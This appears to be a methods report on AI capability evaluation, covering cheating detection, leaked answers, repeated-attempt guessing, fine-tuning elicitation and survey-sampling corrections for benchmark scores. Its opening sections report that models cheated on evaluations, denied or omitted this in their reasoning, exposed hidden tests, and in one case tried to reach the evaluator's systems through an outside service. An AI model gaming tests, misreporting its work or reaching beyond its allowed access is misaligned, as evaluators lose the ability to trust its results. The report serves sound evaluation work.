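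All five models in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study of its cybersecurity tests, sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched for solutions online, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes largely to differences in training. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and to the best of its knowledge it has not missed any successful cheating.

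Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models in AISI's study did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Evaluators therefore have to look at what the model did. If the probe has nine passes, someone can usually read all nine transcripts. That is harder with long tasks, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. CAISI has other AI models review transcripts and gives them a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. AISI tested its own automated monitor on cheating that people had already found, to measure how much the monitor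 missed. If a monitor catches 80% of such cases and flags eight passes, the true number of passes that involved cheating is probably closer to ten. It may well be higher, since the cases that people find are likely to be the ones that are easier to detect.

Evaluators can also include a few tasks that no honest solution can pass, such as a coding task whose hidden tests contradict its instructions, so that any pass is a false success. AISI once ran an impossible task because of a setup error. The model persisted to the point of running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but evaluators who include impossible tasks on purpose need a secure place to run them.

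### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon, measured in human working time, under three scoring rules.

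| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on these tasks as on others of similar length |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | The model could have done all these tasks honestly |

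Counting runs where the model cheated as failures is probably too harsh, since a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes is probably too generous, because stealing an answer gives no evidence that the model could have worked it out. Leaving them out overstates the model's capability if it mostly cheated when it was stuck.

Leaving out the cheating runs also discards scarce data. METR (2026) estimates that only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Without the cheating runs, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long time horizon. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. A later update to the suite added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),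 so losing a few runs should matter less in future.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

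With an ordinary pass rate, the two extreme rules, counting every cheated task as a failure or every one as a pass, at least give a range. If a model passes four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three, its honest score would have been between 40% and 70%. Leaving out the cheated tasks gives 4/7, or 57%, but this relies on the untested assumption that the model would have passed them at the same rate as the other seven.

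It is better to close the loophole, state the rule clearly in the instructions, and rerun those tasks. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. Evaluators should do this for every model they compare, because cheating rates vary widely. Rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

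### Leaked answers and helpful hints

A model can also pass without breaking any rule, because it saw the solution during training or found it online. To check for this, evaluators can rewrite the tasks with new numbers, names and settings. If a model solves 16 of 20 published problems but only 10 of 20 rewritten ones, 50% is a better estimate of its ability than 80%, as long as the rewriting didn't make the problems harder. To help check that, evaluators can test an older model trained before the originals came out, which should do about equally well on both versions if the two are equally hard.

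When a probe's answers are online, evaluators can block the web or record which pages the model opens. A complete ban is often too strict because most jobs involve looking things up. Blocking only the pages that contain the solution may be enough. Kapoor and colleagues note that internet access makes it hard to tell whether a model can do a type of task or has just found one solution. It also makes tests from different years hard to compare, because more information is online each year.

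Graders can reveal answers too, for example in an error message that prints the expected output. Evaluators should read everything the grader sends back to the model, then repeat the test with a grader that sends back nothing.

Human help is harder to judge. Solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) for an agent doesn't help it write an app, but telling it which file contains the bug may do the hardest part of a repair. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance which capability the test measures, which makes these two kinds of help easier to tell apart. If the team is still unsure, it can restart the run several times from just before the hint and send a neutral message instead, such as "please check your work". If the model recovers about as often as with the hint, the hint probably made little difference.

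### Passing once in many tries

Repeated attempts recover successes that bad luck would hide, but they also reward guessing. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each try, the probability that it passes at least once in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In the opening example, the model could not do 12 of the 21 probed tasks. With 20 such guesses at each, it would pass about eight of them by luck (12 × 0.64 = 7.7). Adding the nine real successes gives nearly 17 passes out of 21, which would raise the estimated capability from 60% to 86%.

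Success within 20 tries is still a real capability for a user who can recognise a right answer. At a 5% success rate per try, each success takes 20 tries on average, which may be practical. A user who can't check the answers has to pick one of the 20 and will be right about 5% of the time.

A slightly unreliable check is much less useful than it seems. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and only 5% of wrong ones. If a model produces 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones in 1,000 tries, the check accepts all 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong.

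It also matters whether the task can be passed by guessing. Nobody writes a long proof or a working exploit by blind guessing, so even one legitimate success in 100 tries shows some ability. For tasks with short answers, evaluators can give a much weaker model the same number of tries. If it passes nearly as often, the task mostly tests guessing.

### Picking the best of many noisy results

Luck also inflates the score when a team picks the best of several prompts or scaffolds. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, and with each one the model has a 43% chance of solving each of 21 tasks. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 60% on average, although it is no better than the others. The team can correct for this by running that prompt again and reporting only the new score.

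*The Capability Frontier*, a June 2026 paper, deals with the same problem in choosing between models. It estimates how well a group of 21 models would do on 16 benchmarks if an "oracle" sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The usual calculation takes several answers from each model, picks the model with the highest share of right answers on each question, and reports that share. But the winner on a given question has often just been lucky. If all the models were equally good, the score would be too high by roughly

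σ × √(2 ln *L* / *G*)

where *L* is the number of models, *G* is the number of answers from each, and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Four times as many answers would halve the error.

The paper's main correction calculates the score with different numbers of answers per model, plots how it falls as that number rises, and extends the curve to estimate the score with unlimited answers. A second method estimates each model's chance of success from the question's difficulty and topic. The correction lowered the oracle's average score only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but lowered its score on BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 53.6% to 49.1%. The researchers had only ten answers from each model per question, while their simulations suggested that the simplest curve needs about 50. They used a more flexible curve and checked it on simulated data, but some uncertainty remains.

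After this correction, the oracle made 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model on each benchmark. The paper's title claims that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance". That figure comes from a more generous setup in which all 21 models answer every question ten times, and a perfect judge that costs nothing picks a right answer if any of the 210 is right. The average score rises from 82.4% to 95.2%, a gain of 13 points. The title is misleading because the 82% is the average reduction in the error rate.

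The 82% figure is flattering even as an error reduction. It weights every benchmark equally, and five of them reached a 100% reduction. On four of those five, the best model already scored 94% or more. The error reduction calculated from the average scores is 73%. One of the five is GPQA Diamond, which consists of science questions with four options each. If a judge always picked the right answer when at least one model gave it, 21 models guessing at random once each would score 99.8% (1 − 0.75²¹), so a perfect score on this benchmark means very little.

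None of this shows that any one model can do more than its benchmark score suggests. All eleven authors list Martian as an affiliation, and the company benefits from a large figure because it sells software that chooses between models. The correction for results that come out on top by luck is still useful to anyone who compares many noisy results.

### Uncovering a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning can raise a score by uncovering a skill the model already had or by teaching it a new one. Examples can uncover a skill by showing the model what form an answer should take, or that it should attempt the task at all. If the examples also have to supply the knowledge, they teach a new skill. The distinction is blurry, but three checks help to draw it.

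Success on held-out tasks, which the model did not see during fine-tuning, shows that it hasn't just memorised answers. Fine-tuning may still have taught it the skill, since a child who has just learned long division can also solve new problems. Holding out a whole type of task is more informative. If fine-tuning on examples of website attacks also makes the model better at breaking codes, the examples probably didn't teach it cryptography.

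Fine-tuning a model on very few examples limits how much it can learn from them. An evaluator can fine-tune separate copies of the model on 5, 10, 50 and 500 examples and plot the scores. If the score jumps after ten examples and then levels off, the model probably had the skill already. A steady climb suggests that the model is learning the skill from the examples, although bad habits may also take many examples to remove.

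Giving the same fine-tuning to a comparison model known to lack the skill provides a rough estimate of how much the fine-tuning teaches. The comparison model should be about the same size as the model under test, and could be one whose developer filtered the subject out of its training data. Suppose the model under test rises from 20% to 50% on held-out tasks, while the comparison model rises from 5% to 15%. If teaching accounts for 10 points in both, the other 20 points gained by the model under test probably come from skill it already had. However, a model that knows related subjects may learn faster, so the teaching effect may differ between the two. Models that aren't sandbagging also often improve with fine-tuning, so a gain alone is not evidence of sandbagging.

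The distinction may matter less for an open model, because an attacker can fine-tune it anyway. The evaluator should then report the result as what the model can do after that much training, not what it could do at release.

### What to test next

More than one cause may be at work, so evaluators should fix cheating and leaks before they interpret the remaining gap.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | Next test |
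|---|---|---|
| Probe passes involve hidden tests, altered checks or forbidden systems | Cheating | Close the loophole and rerun |
| The model passes published tasks but fails rewritten ones | Leaked or searchable answers | Use unpublished tasks and block pages with solutions |
| Passes come soon after a person steps in | A hint that did part of the task | Restart before the hint and send a neutral message |
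| Short-answer tasks pass only after many tries | Guessing | Count the first answer only, and give a weaker model the same tries |
| The best of several set-ups wins by a wide margin on few tasks | Luck | Run the winner again on new tasks |
| The score climbs steadily with more training examples | Teaching | Fine-tune a comparison model that lacks the skill |
| The probe scores below the broad evaluation on the same tasks | False passes in the broad evaluation, or a fault in the probe | Read the transcripts from both |
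| The probe scores higher and none of these checks explains it | A real elicitation gap | Try the same set-up on more of the failed tasks |

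## Choosing which tasks to probe and correcting the broad score

Once a team has dealt with cheating, leaks and luck, any remaining gap between the probe and the broad evaluation applies only to the tasks it probed. Most evaluators want a score for the whole suite. Whether they can get one from the probe depends on how the team chose those tasks and on the formula it uses to extend the result to the others.

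Survey statisticians have a standard method for correcting a broad, quick measurement, called two-phase or double sampling. The evaluator runs a quick test on every task, runs a thorough test on a random subset, and uses the results from the subset to correct the quick results for all the tasks. Jerzy Neyman set out the method in 1938 for surveys of people, where it may take a long interview to establish the fact of interest but only one quick question to establish a related fact. In 2002 Jonathan Bart and Susan Earnst applied it to counts of nesting birds. Surveyors covered many plots quickly, searched some of them thoroughly, and used the ratio of the quick counts to the thorough ones to correct the rest.

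### A worked example with 400 tasks

Suppose a model passes 120 of the 400 tasks in a broad evaluation, or 30%. The evaluator draws 80 of the 400 at random, whether or not the model passed them, and a team probes all 80. The rest of this section uses these invented numbers.

| Broad result | Tasks in the suite | Tasks probed | Passed the probe | Probe pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 120 | 28 | 26 | 93% |
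| Fail | 280 | 52 | 19 | 37% |
| All | 400 | 80 | 45 | 56% |

The probe set includes 28 tasks that the model passed in the broad evaluation, to catch false successes. The model failed the probe on 2 of them, perhaps because the team had closed a loophole.

To correct the broad score, the evaluator weights the probe's pass rate in each group by that group's share of the suite:

corrected estimate = 0.30 × 26/28 + 0.70 × 19/52 = 53.4%

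This implies that the model can do about 111 of the 120 tasks it passed and 102 of the 280 it failed. Statisticians call the result a post-stratified estimate, because it sorts the tasks into groups (strata) after the draw. Its standard error, which measures how far the luck of the draw typically moves the estimate, is

√(0.30² × 0.93 × 0.07 / 28 + 0.70² × 0.37 × 0.63 / 52) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 44% to 63%, and over 90% of the variance comes from the failed tasks. If the evaluator cares only about these 400 tasks, the standard error falls to about 4.4 points, since 80 of them no longer need estimating. If the 400 stand for a larger family of tasks, it rises slightly, because the 30% is then an estimate too.

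### Five formulas for the same results

Other formulas give quite different answers from the same 80 probes.

| Method | Estimate | b | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected probe mean | 56.3% | 0 | 5.5 points |
| Post-stratified estimate | 53.4% | 0.56 | 4.9 points |
| Difference estimator | 51.3% | 1 | 5.3 points |
| Ratio estimator | 48.2% | 1.61 | 7.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 46.6% | 1.92 | 8.1 points |

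They disagree because the draw was slightly lopsided. The model had passed 35% of the probed tasks (28 of 80) in the broad evaluation, but only 30% of the suite. A five-point difference is ordinary luck with 80 tasks, but it means that the subset was probably a little easier than the suite. All five methods can be written as a correction for this:

estimate = probe pass rate in the subset + b × (broad pass rate in the suite − broad pass rate in the subset)

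With the numbers filled in, this is 56.3% minus five points times b, where b is how many points the probe score should move for each one-point change in the broad score. Each method sets b differently.

The uncorrected probe mean sets b to zero, so it ignores the broad results. It requires only that the tasks be drawn at random, and it would be right on average over many draws. But it doesn't account for the fact that this draw was on the easy side.

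The difference estimator adds the average gain from probing to the broad score, giving 0.30 + (45 − 28)/80 = 51.3%. This sets b to 1, which assumes that each extra broad pass comes with one extra probe pass. In the example, an extra broad pass comes with only 0.56 of an extra probe pass (26/28 − 19/52), because the model also passes the probe on many tasks it failed in the broad evaluation. The difference estimator is right on average, but it over-corrects when the share of broad passes in the probed sample differs from the share in the full set.

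Bart and Earnst estimate bird numbers with the ratio estimator, which here gives 0.30 × 45/28 = 48.2%. It works best when the true number is roughly proportional to the quick count, so that plots with no sightings have few birds. These tasks fit that pattern poorly, because the model could do more than a third of the 52 tasks it failed in the broad evaluation.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published their formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is the equation for the recorded pass rate from the start of this report, solved for capability:

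capability = (recorded pass rate − false-success rate) / (detectability − false-success rate)

The broad evaluation had recorded passes on 26 of the 45 tasks that the model passed in the probe, so detectability is 26/45. It had also recorded passes on 2 of the 35 tasks that the model failed in the probe, so the false-success rate is 2/35. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives (0.30 − 0.057)/(0.578 − 0.057) = 46.6%. But a subset with too many broad passes makes the broad evaluation look more sensitive than it is. For the whole suite, the post-stratified estimate implies a detectability of about 52% and a false-success rate of about 4.6%, and with those rates the formula also gives 53.4%.

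When the probed tasks are a random subset of the same suite, the post-stratified estimate is the best of the five. It relies on the rates at which broad passes and broad failures pass the probe, which can be estimated directly from a random subset. The Rogan–Gladen formula makes more sense when detectability and the false-success rate come from a different set of tasks, though they may not carry over, as the next section discusses.

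An evaluator can also avoid choosing among the five formulas by drawing exactly 24 tasks that passed the broad evaluation and 56 that failed, matching the suite's 30% and 70%. The correction is then zero, and all five formulas give the same answer. Since the broad results are available before the probe starts, there is little reason not to draw the tasks this way.

### The same idea in machine learning

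Machine-learning researchers call this approach prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model predicts the outcome for every item, people measure the true outcome for a few, and the average error on those few corrects the average prediction. The corrected average is unbiased however bad the predictions are. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out that survey statisticians had the same formula for averages in 1976.

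A later version, PPI++, estimates b from the data instead of fixing it at 1. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) matches it to the regression estimator, another survey method. When the broad result is pass or fail, the best b is 0.56, so regression gives exactly the post-stratified 53.4%. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) prove in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* that, if the sample is large, the corrected estimate with the best b is at least as precise as the expensive measurements alone.

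That guarantee doesn't hold for small samples, because the evaluator also has to estimate b. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the correction helps only if the correlation between the two measurements exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of probed tasks. With 80 probed tasks the threshold is 0.11, well below the example's correlation of 0.54. With five it would be 0.58, so the probe mean alone would be the safer estimate. Pass-or-fail results aren't normally distributed, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

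Song and colleagues also warn against "double-dipping", which means training the predictor on the same items that later correct it. An evaluation team can easily make the equivalent mistake by probing 80 tasks, using what it learns to repair the broad test's scaffold, and rerunning the broad test on all 400. The two tests will then agree well on those 80 tasks but probably less well on the other 320, so the correction will be too small. The team should either keep the original broad results or draw a fresh subset to probe after the repair.

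### How much the broad score saves

Correcting the probe mean with 400 broad results reduced the standard error only from 5.5 points to 4.9. The general formula depends on how closely the two results go together. If ρ is their correlation and π is the share of tasks probed, then

standard error after correction = standard error of the probe alone × √(1 − (1 − π) × ρ²)

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent formula for the gain in precision. In the example, ρ² is 0.29 and π is 0.20, so the multiplier is 0.875. An uncorrected probe would need 104 tasks to be equally precise, so the broad results add about as much precision as 24 extra probes.

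A large elicitation gap makes a weak correlation almost inevitable, because the broad failures are then a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. If there are no false successes and detectability is the same on every task, then

ρ² = detectability × (1 − capability) / (1 − capability × detectability)

For a model that can do 60% of the tasks, with a fifth of the suite probed, this gives the following:

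| Detectability of the broad test | ρ² | 80 probed tasks are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 104 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 130 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 214 |

So the less accurate the broad score is, the less it reduces the amount of probing needed. This is somewhat disappointing for anyone hoping to probe a handful of tasks and rely on the broad evaluation for the rest.

Published savings look larger. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often GPT-4 answered people's questions better than Claude 2.1 did, using 1,073 comparisons from the Chatbot Arena website. A small model gave a cheap verdict on each comparison, and the expensive verdict was the majority of ten judgments by a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. To reach a typical error of five points, the paper's method cost about 40% as much as using expensive verdicts alone, and about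 50% as much on a version of the data with only the clearest and the most doubtful comparisons.

These results, like most research on PPI for AI evaluation, concern graders. A cheap grader and an expensive one judge the same answer, and a good cheap grader often agrees with the expensive one. A probe instead produces a new answer, using better tools and more attempts. Angelopoulos and colleagues say the expensive rater could be a model with tools or more computation for reasoning, but it would still be rating answers. The mathematics only requires two results for each task, so it also works for elicitation gaps. But that use extends the research, so an evaluator shouldn't budget for a 60% saving.

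### Why interesting failures cannot stand in for the suite

To see how probing only promising failures affects the estimate, suppose that 80 of the 280 failures were near misses, where the model had almost finished. With a probe, the model would pass 60 of those 80 and 42 of the other 200, for a total of 102 of 280, or 36%, in line with the random draw.

A team that probes 40 of the near misses will see about 30 passes, or 75%. If it applies this rate to all 280 failures, the corrected estimate becomes 0.30 × 26/28 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 80%, which is 27 points too high. Probing all 80 near misses wouldn't help. The pass rate would still be 75%, and the team would still know nothing about the other 200 failures, so capability could be anywhere from 43% to 93%.

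Evaluators can favour near misses without biasing the corrected score if every task has a known chance of selection and they weight the results accordingly. For example, they might give each near miss a 50% chance of selection and every other failure a 10% chance.

| Type of failure | In the suite | Probed | Passed | Weight | Weighted passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 80 | 40 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
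| Other | 200 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| All | 280 | 60 | 34 | – | 100 |

Each probed task gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of tasks it represents. The raw pass rate is 34/60, or 57%, but the weighted pass rate is 100/280, or 36%. The weighted rate gives a corrected estimate of 52.9%, close to the value from the simple random draw.

Large weights let a single result move the estimate a lot. In the table, one more pass among the 20 other failures would add ten weighted passes, or 2.5 points of the suite's score. Weighting also fails if some tasks have no chance of selection. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, rule this out by requiring every selection probability to stay above a fixed minimum. If a team has no interest in certain tasks, it should remove them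 from the suite before the draw and say so.

Song and colleagues note that the assumption of a representative subset is largely untestable in practice, so the evaluator has to design the probe so that it holds. If people chose tasks for unrecorded reasons related to the outcome, such as a hunch that the model would succeed, both the corrected estimate and the plain probe mean will be biased.

A team that has already probed 40 hand-picked failures can still use the results. It can treat those 40 as a separate group with known results and draw a random sample from the other 240. If 15 of 50 randomly chosen tasks pass, the estimate is that 72 of the 240 would pass. Adding the 30 hand-picked passes gives 102 of the 280, the correct total. The same method works for tasks that are important for safety. The evaluator can probe all of them, give each a weight of one, and sample from the rest.

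### How many tasks to probe, and which ones

The best share to probe depends on the cost of each test and on how well the broad results predict the probe's. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a rule for it. When the predictions are well calibrated, it reduces to

share to probe = √((cost of a broad run / cost of a probe) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²)

In the example, (1 − ρ²)/ρ² is about 2.4. If a probe costs 60 times as much as a broad run, the best share of tasks to probe is 20%, which is what the evaluator chose. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the best share is 5%. The rule assumes that the evaluator can always add more tasks to the broad test. If the suite is fixed at 400 tasks and the broad results are already in hand, any money left over should go to more probes.

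Calibration can determine whether the broad test is worth running. If the evaluator enters the broad results as zeros and ones, they disagree with the probe on 21 of the 80 tasks, an average squared error of 0.26. This exceeds the variance of the probe results, 0.25, so under the original rule the evaluator would skip the broad test and probe every task. But if the evaluator replaces each broad pass with 0.93 and each failure with 0.37, the observed probe pass rates for the two groups, the error drops to 0.17 and the broad test becomes worth running. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly adjusted their cheap verdicts before using them.

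Next comes the choice of which tasks to probe. More probes should go to groups where the result is hard to predict, and fewer to groups where probing is dear. The classical rule, which is also named after Neyman, sets

number probed in a group ∝ group size × √(p × (1 − p)) / √(cost of one probe)

where p is the expected pass rate in the group. The middle term is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. For the 120 broad passes it is 0.26, and for the 280 failures it is 0.48. With equal costs, 80 probes should therefore include about 15 passes and 65 failures, not 24 and 56. If a failure costs four times as much to probe as a pass, perhaps because it needs much longer runs, the same money is better spent on 28 passes and 62 failures.

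The gains are small. Changing the split from 24 and 56 to 15 and 65 lowers the standard error from 4.8 points to 4.6, and allowing for cost lowers it to 4.5. Careful allocation is worthwhile when groups differ much more than these two do. Grouping failures by their recorded reasons may produce such differences, since a run that hit its token limit is much harder to judge than one in which the model misunderstood the question.

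Allocation can also backfire if the evaluator is wrong about where the uncertainty lies. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on collections of AI answers that people had already rated. They hid the ratings, revealed only those each method selected, and compared the resulting estimates with the average of all the ratings. They started with the same kind of estimate as the 53.4%, sorting the answers into ten groups by automatic score, drawing from each group in proportion to its size, and taking a weighted average of the human ratings.

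In eight tests on human preferences, leaving the grouping out of this simple method raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. With the grouping in place, even the best possible linear PPI-type correction reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, because the grouping had already captured most of the information in the automatic scores.

The results for unequal allocation varied far more. Liu and colleagues used the automatic scores to guess where human ratings would vary, and gave those groups more of the ratings. Among 19 question-answering systems, this reduced the error for 13, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for 6, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the automatic scores for one group were almost all close to 1, so the rule cut that group from 25 ratings to 5, although people had rejected 23% of its answers.

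An evaluator who assumes that every broad pass is genuine would make the same mistake, probe no passes, and never discover the false ones. Probing at least a few tasks in every group is safer. Liu and colleagues recommend plain proportional sampling unless earlier data shows that something more elaborate works better. This seems right for probes too, since earlier data on them will usually be even scarcer.

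More accurate average scores also don't guarantee more accurate rankings. With 250 ratings per system, the unequal allocation identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. An evaluator using the probe to choose between models should test each model on the same tasks, so that some of the sampling error cancels out.

Sometimes there is a useful intermediate test between the broad run and the full probe, such as the same scaffold with ten times the tokens. An evaluator could do the broad run on all 400 tasks, the intermediate test on 160 and the full probe on 40. If the broad run scores 30%, the intermediate test adds 12 points on average, and the full probe adds another 11, the estimate is 53%. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a budget among several such measurements.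 Its experiments are again on graders, including some that differ only in how much reasoning they do.

### Probing in waves, and when to stop

Nobody knows the pass rates in advance, so a team may want to probe in waves. It can start with a small random draw, see where the results vary, and adjust the selection probabilities for the next draw. Kluger and Bates work out the weights. Suppose a task has a 10% chance of selection in wave one and, if not picked, a 30% chance in wave two. Its chance of being a wave-two task is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, so it gets a weight of 1/0.27, or about 3.7. The team makes a weighted estimate from each wave, then averages the estimates, giving each wave a share fixed beforehand.

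Pooling the waves can produce misleading estimates because the first wave's results affect how many tasks the team adds to each group. When Liu and colleagues pooled ratings, their estimates were off by up to 1.8 points on average, and the usual 95% intervals contained the right answer only 75% to 91% of the time. Averaging the learned allocation with one set in advance reduced the error for most of the 19 systems, but the intervals were still too narrow.

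Some methods decide at random, separately for each task, whether to probe it. This controls only the expected number of probes. With 400 tasks and a 20% chance for each, a team could easily end up with anything from 64 to 96 probes. In the main tests by Liu and colleagues, one method of this kind overspent in about 48% of runs. A team with a hard limit on spending should instead draw a fixed number of tasks from each group.

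A team should decide when to stop probing based on precision and cost, never on whether the result looks right. Suppose the true pass rate among failed tasks is 40%. A team probes ten of them, stops if at least five pass, and otherwise probes ten more. Its estimate will average 43%, because it accepts high early results as they are but averages low ones with more data. Checking more often can increase the bias.

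The team should choose a target standard error before the probe begins. For these 400 tasks, drawn in proportion, a standard error of 3 points takes about 134 probes and one of 2 points takes about 213. The team should also set the maximum effort per task in advance. If it gives up early on tasks that look hopeless, the probe will miss more of what the model can do on those tasks, and the corrected estimate will be too low.

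### If the probe misses some of what the model can do

Every formula in this section treats the probe's verdict as the truth. Two-phase sampling corrects the broad score to what the probe would have found on all 400 tasks. If the probe finds only 85% of the tasks the model can do, and records no false successes, the model's true capability is

53.4% / 0.85 ≈ 63%

The standard error doesn't reflect the extra ten points, and probing more tasks wouldn't reveal them either. Probing all 400 would remove the sampling error but still give an estimate of about 53%. The 85% has to come from outside the sample, for instance from the overlap between two independent teams' results. An evaluator without such a figure would learn more from having a second team probe the same 80 tasks than from probing another 80.

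## Adjusting for differences between tasks and between models

The corrections so far apply a model's probe results to the suite the team drew the tasks from. Evaluators often want to use the same correction on a different suite, or on a model nobody has probed. That works only if detectability stays the same, and it usually varies between tasks and between models.

Suppose a broad evaluation detects 90% of the short tasks a model can do but only 30% of the long ones. An evaluator measures detectability on a suite where 80% of the tasks are short. If the model can do the same share of each type, the result is

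0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The evaluator then runs the model on a second suite, half short tasks and half long ones. The model can do half of each, so its true capability is 50%. In the broad evaluation, the model passes 45% of the short tasks and 15% of the long ones, or 30% overall. Dividing 30% by 0.78 gives 38%, which is 12 points too low. Dividing each group's pass rate by that group's detectability gives 50% for both the short tasks (45%/0.9) and the long ones (15%/0.3), so the overall estimate is correct.

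Whether a single factor is justified depends on the mix of short and long tasks among those the model can do, which the evaluator can't see. Checking that two suites contain the same share of long tasks therefore isn't enough. If the model could do 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones in the second suite, it would score 72% and 6%, an average of 39%. Dividing by 0.78 would then give the correct 50%, but only because 80% of the tasks it can do happen to be short, as in the first suite.

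Grouping makes the estimate noisier. With 100 tasks of each type and both detectabilities known exactly, the standard error is about 6.6 points for the grouped estimate and 3.9 for the single-factor estimate, because dividing by 0.3 more than triples the sampling error on the long tasks. Grouping is still the better choice when the single-factor estimate is 12 points off.

When defining the task set, the evaluator also has to decide how much each group counts. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average is about 78% over all the questions, but about 66% if the two subjects count equally.

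### Which properties to record before testing

| Covariate | Why it may change the result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Longer tasks need more tokens | Timed human attempts, or an expert's estimate |
| Domain | A weakness or missing tool may affect one field only | Subject and type of interface |
| Whether the agent can check its work | Models can recover from mistakes they notice | Access to tests, a compiler or a live target |
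| Token budget | A low limit ends runs early | The limit, not the tokens used |
| Refusals | The grader counts them as failures | Refusal rate in a separate trial run |
| Likely exposure in training | Memorised answers add false successes | Date the task or its solution became public |

Human completion time is probably the most useful of these. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 analysis, identified the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. A tenfold increase in the time a skilled person would need went with roughly a five- to tenfold increase in this minimum, although individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget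 below 30 million tokens.

Human time can't replace the other covariates, though. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. The human times are also rough. AISI, for example, timed human experts on just over a third of its cybersecurity tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

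An evaluator should adjust only for properties that the outcome of the run can't affect. The number of tokens used doesn't qualify in a test with feedback, because the run ends as soon as the model succeeds. Short runs are then mostly successes and long runs mostly failures, so grouping by tokens used would make extra tokens look harmful. Whether the model refused during the scored run is also part of the outcome, so refusal is better measured in a separate trial, as suggested in the table.

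Selecting tasks by outcome causes a similar problem. Suppose an old model solves ten easy tasks with 1 million tokens each. A new model solves the same ten with 0.8 million each, plus ten hard ones with 5 million each. The new model averages 2.9 million tokens per solved task, nearly three times the old model's average, even though it uses fewer tokens on every task they both solved. McFadyen and colleagues faced this risk because they measured each model's efficiency only on the tasks it had solved at least twice. They repeated the analysis on the tasks that every model had solved, and the overall pattern held.

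They also defined a task's difficulty by how often the tested models solved it. This definition is reasonable for describing progress between model generations, but it would be circular in a detectability correction, because tasks on which the broad evaluation tends to miss a model's capability would look hard.

### A logistic model of detectability

With two groups, an evaluator can simply estimate each detectability separately. With three task lengths, five domains, two budgets and four models there are 120 combinations, and most will contain few probed tasks or none. A logistic model fills the gaps by adding up separate effects:

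ln(*d* / (1 − *d*)) = baseline + task effects + model effect + interactions

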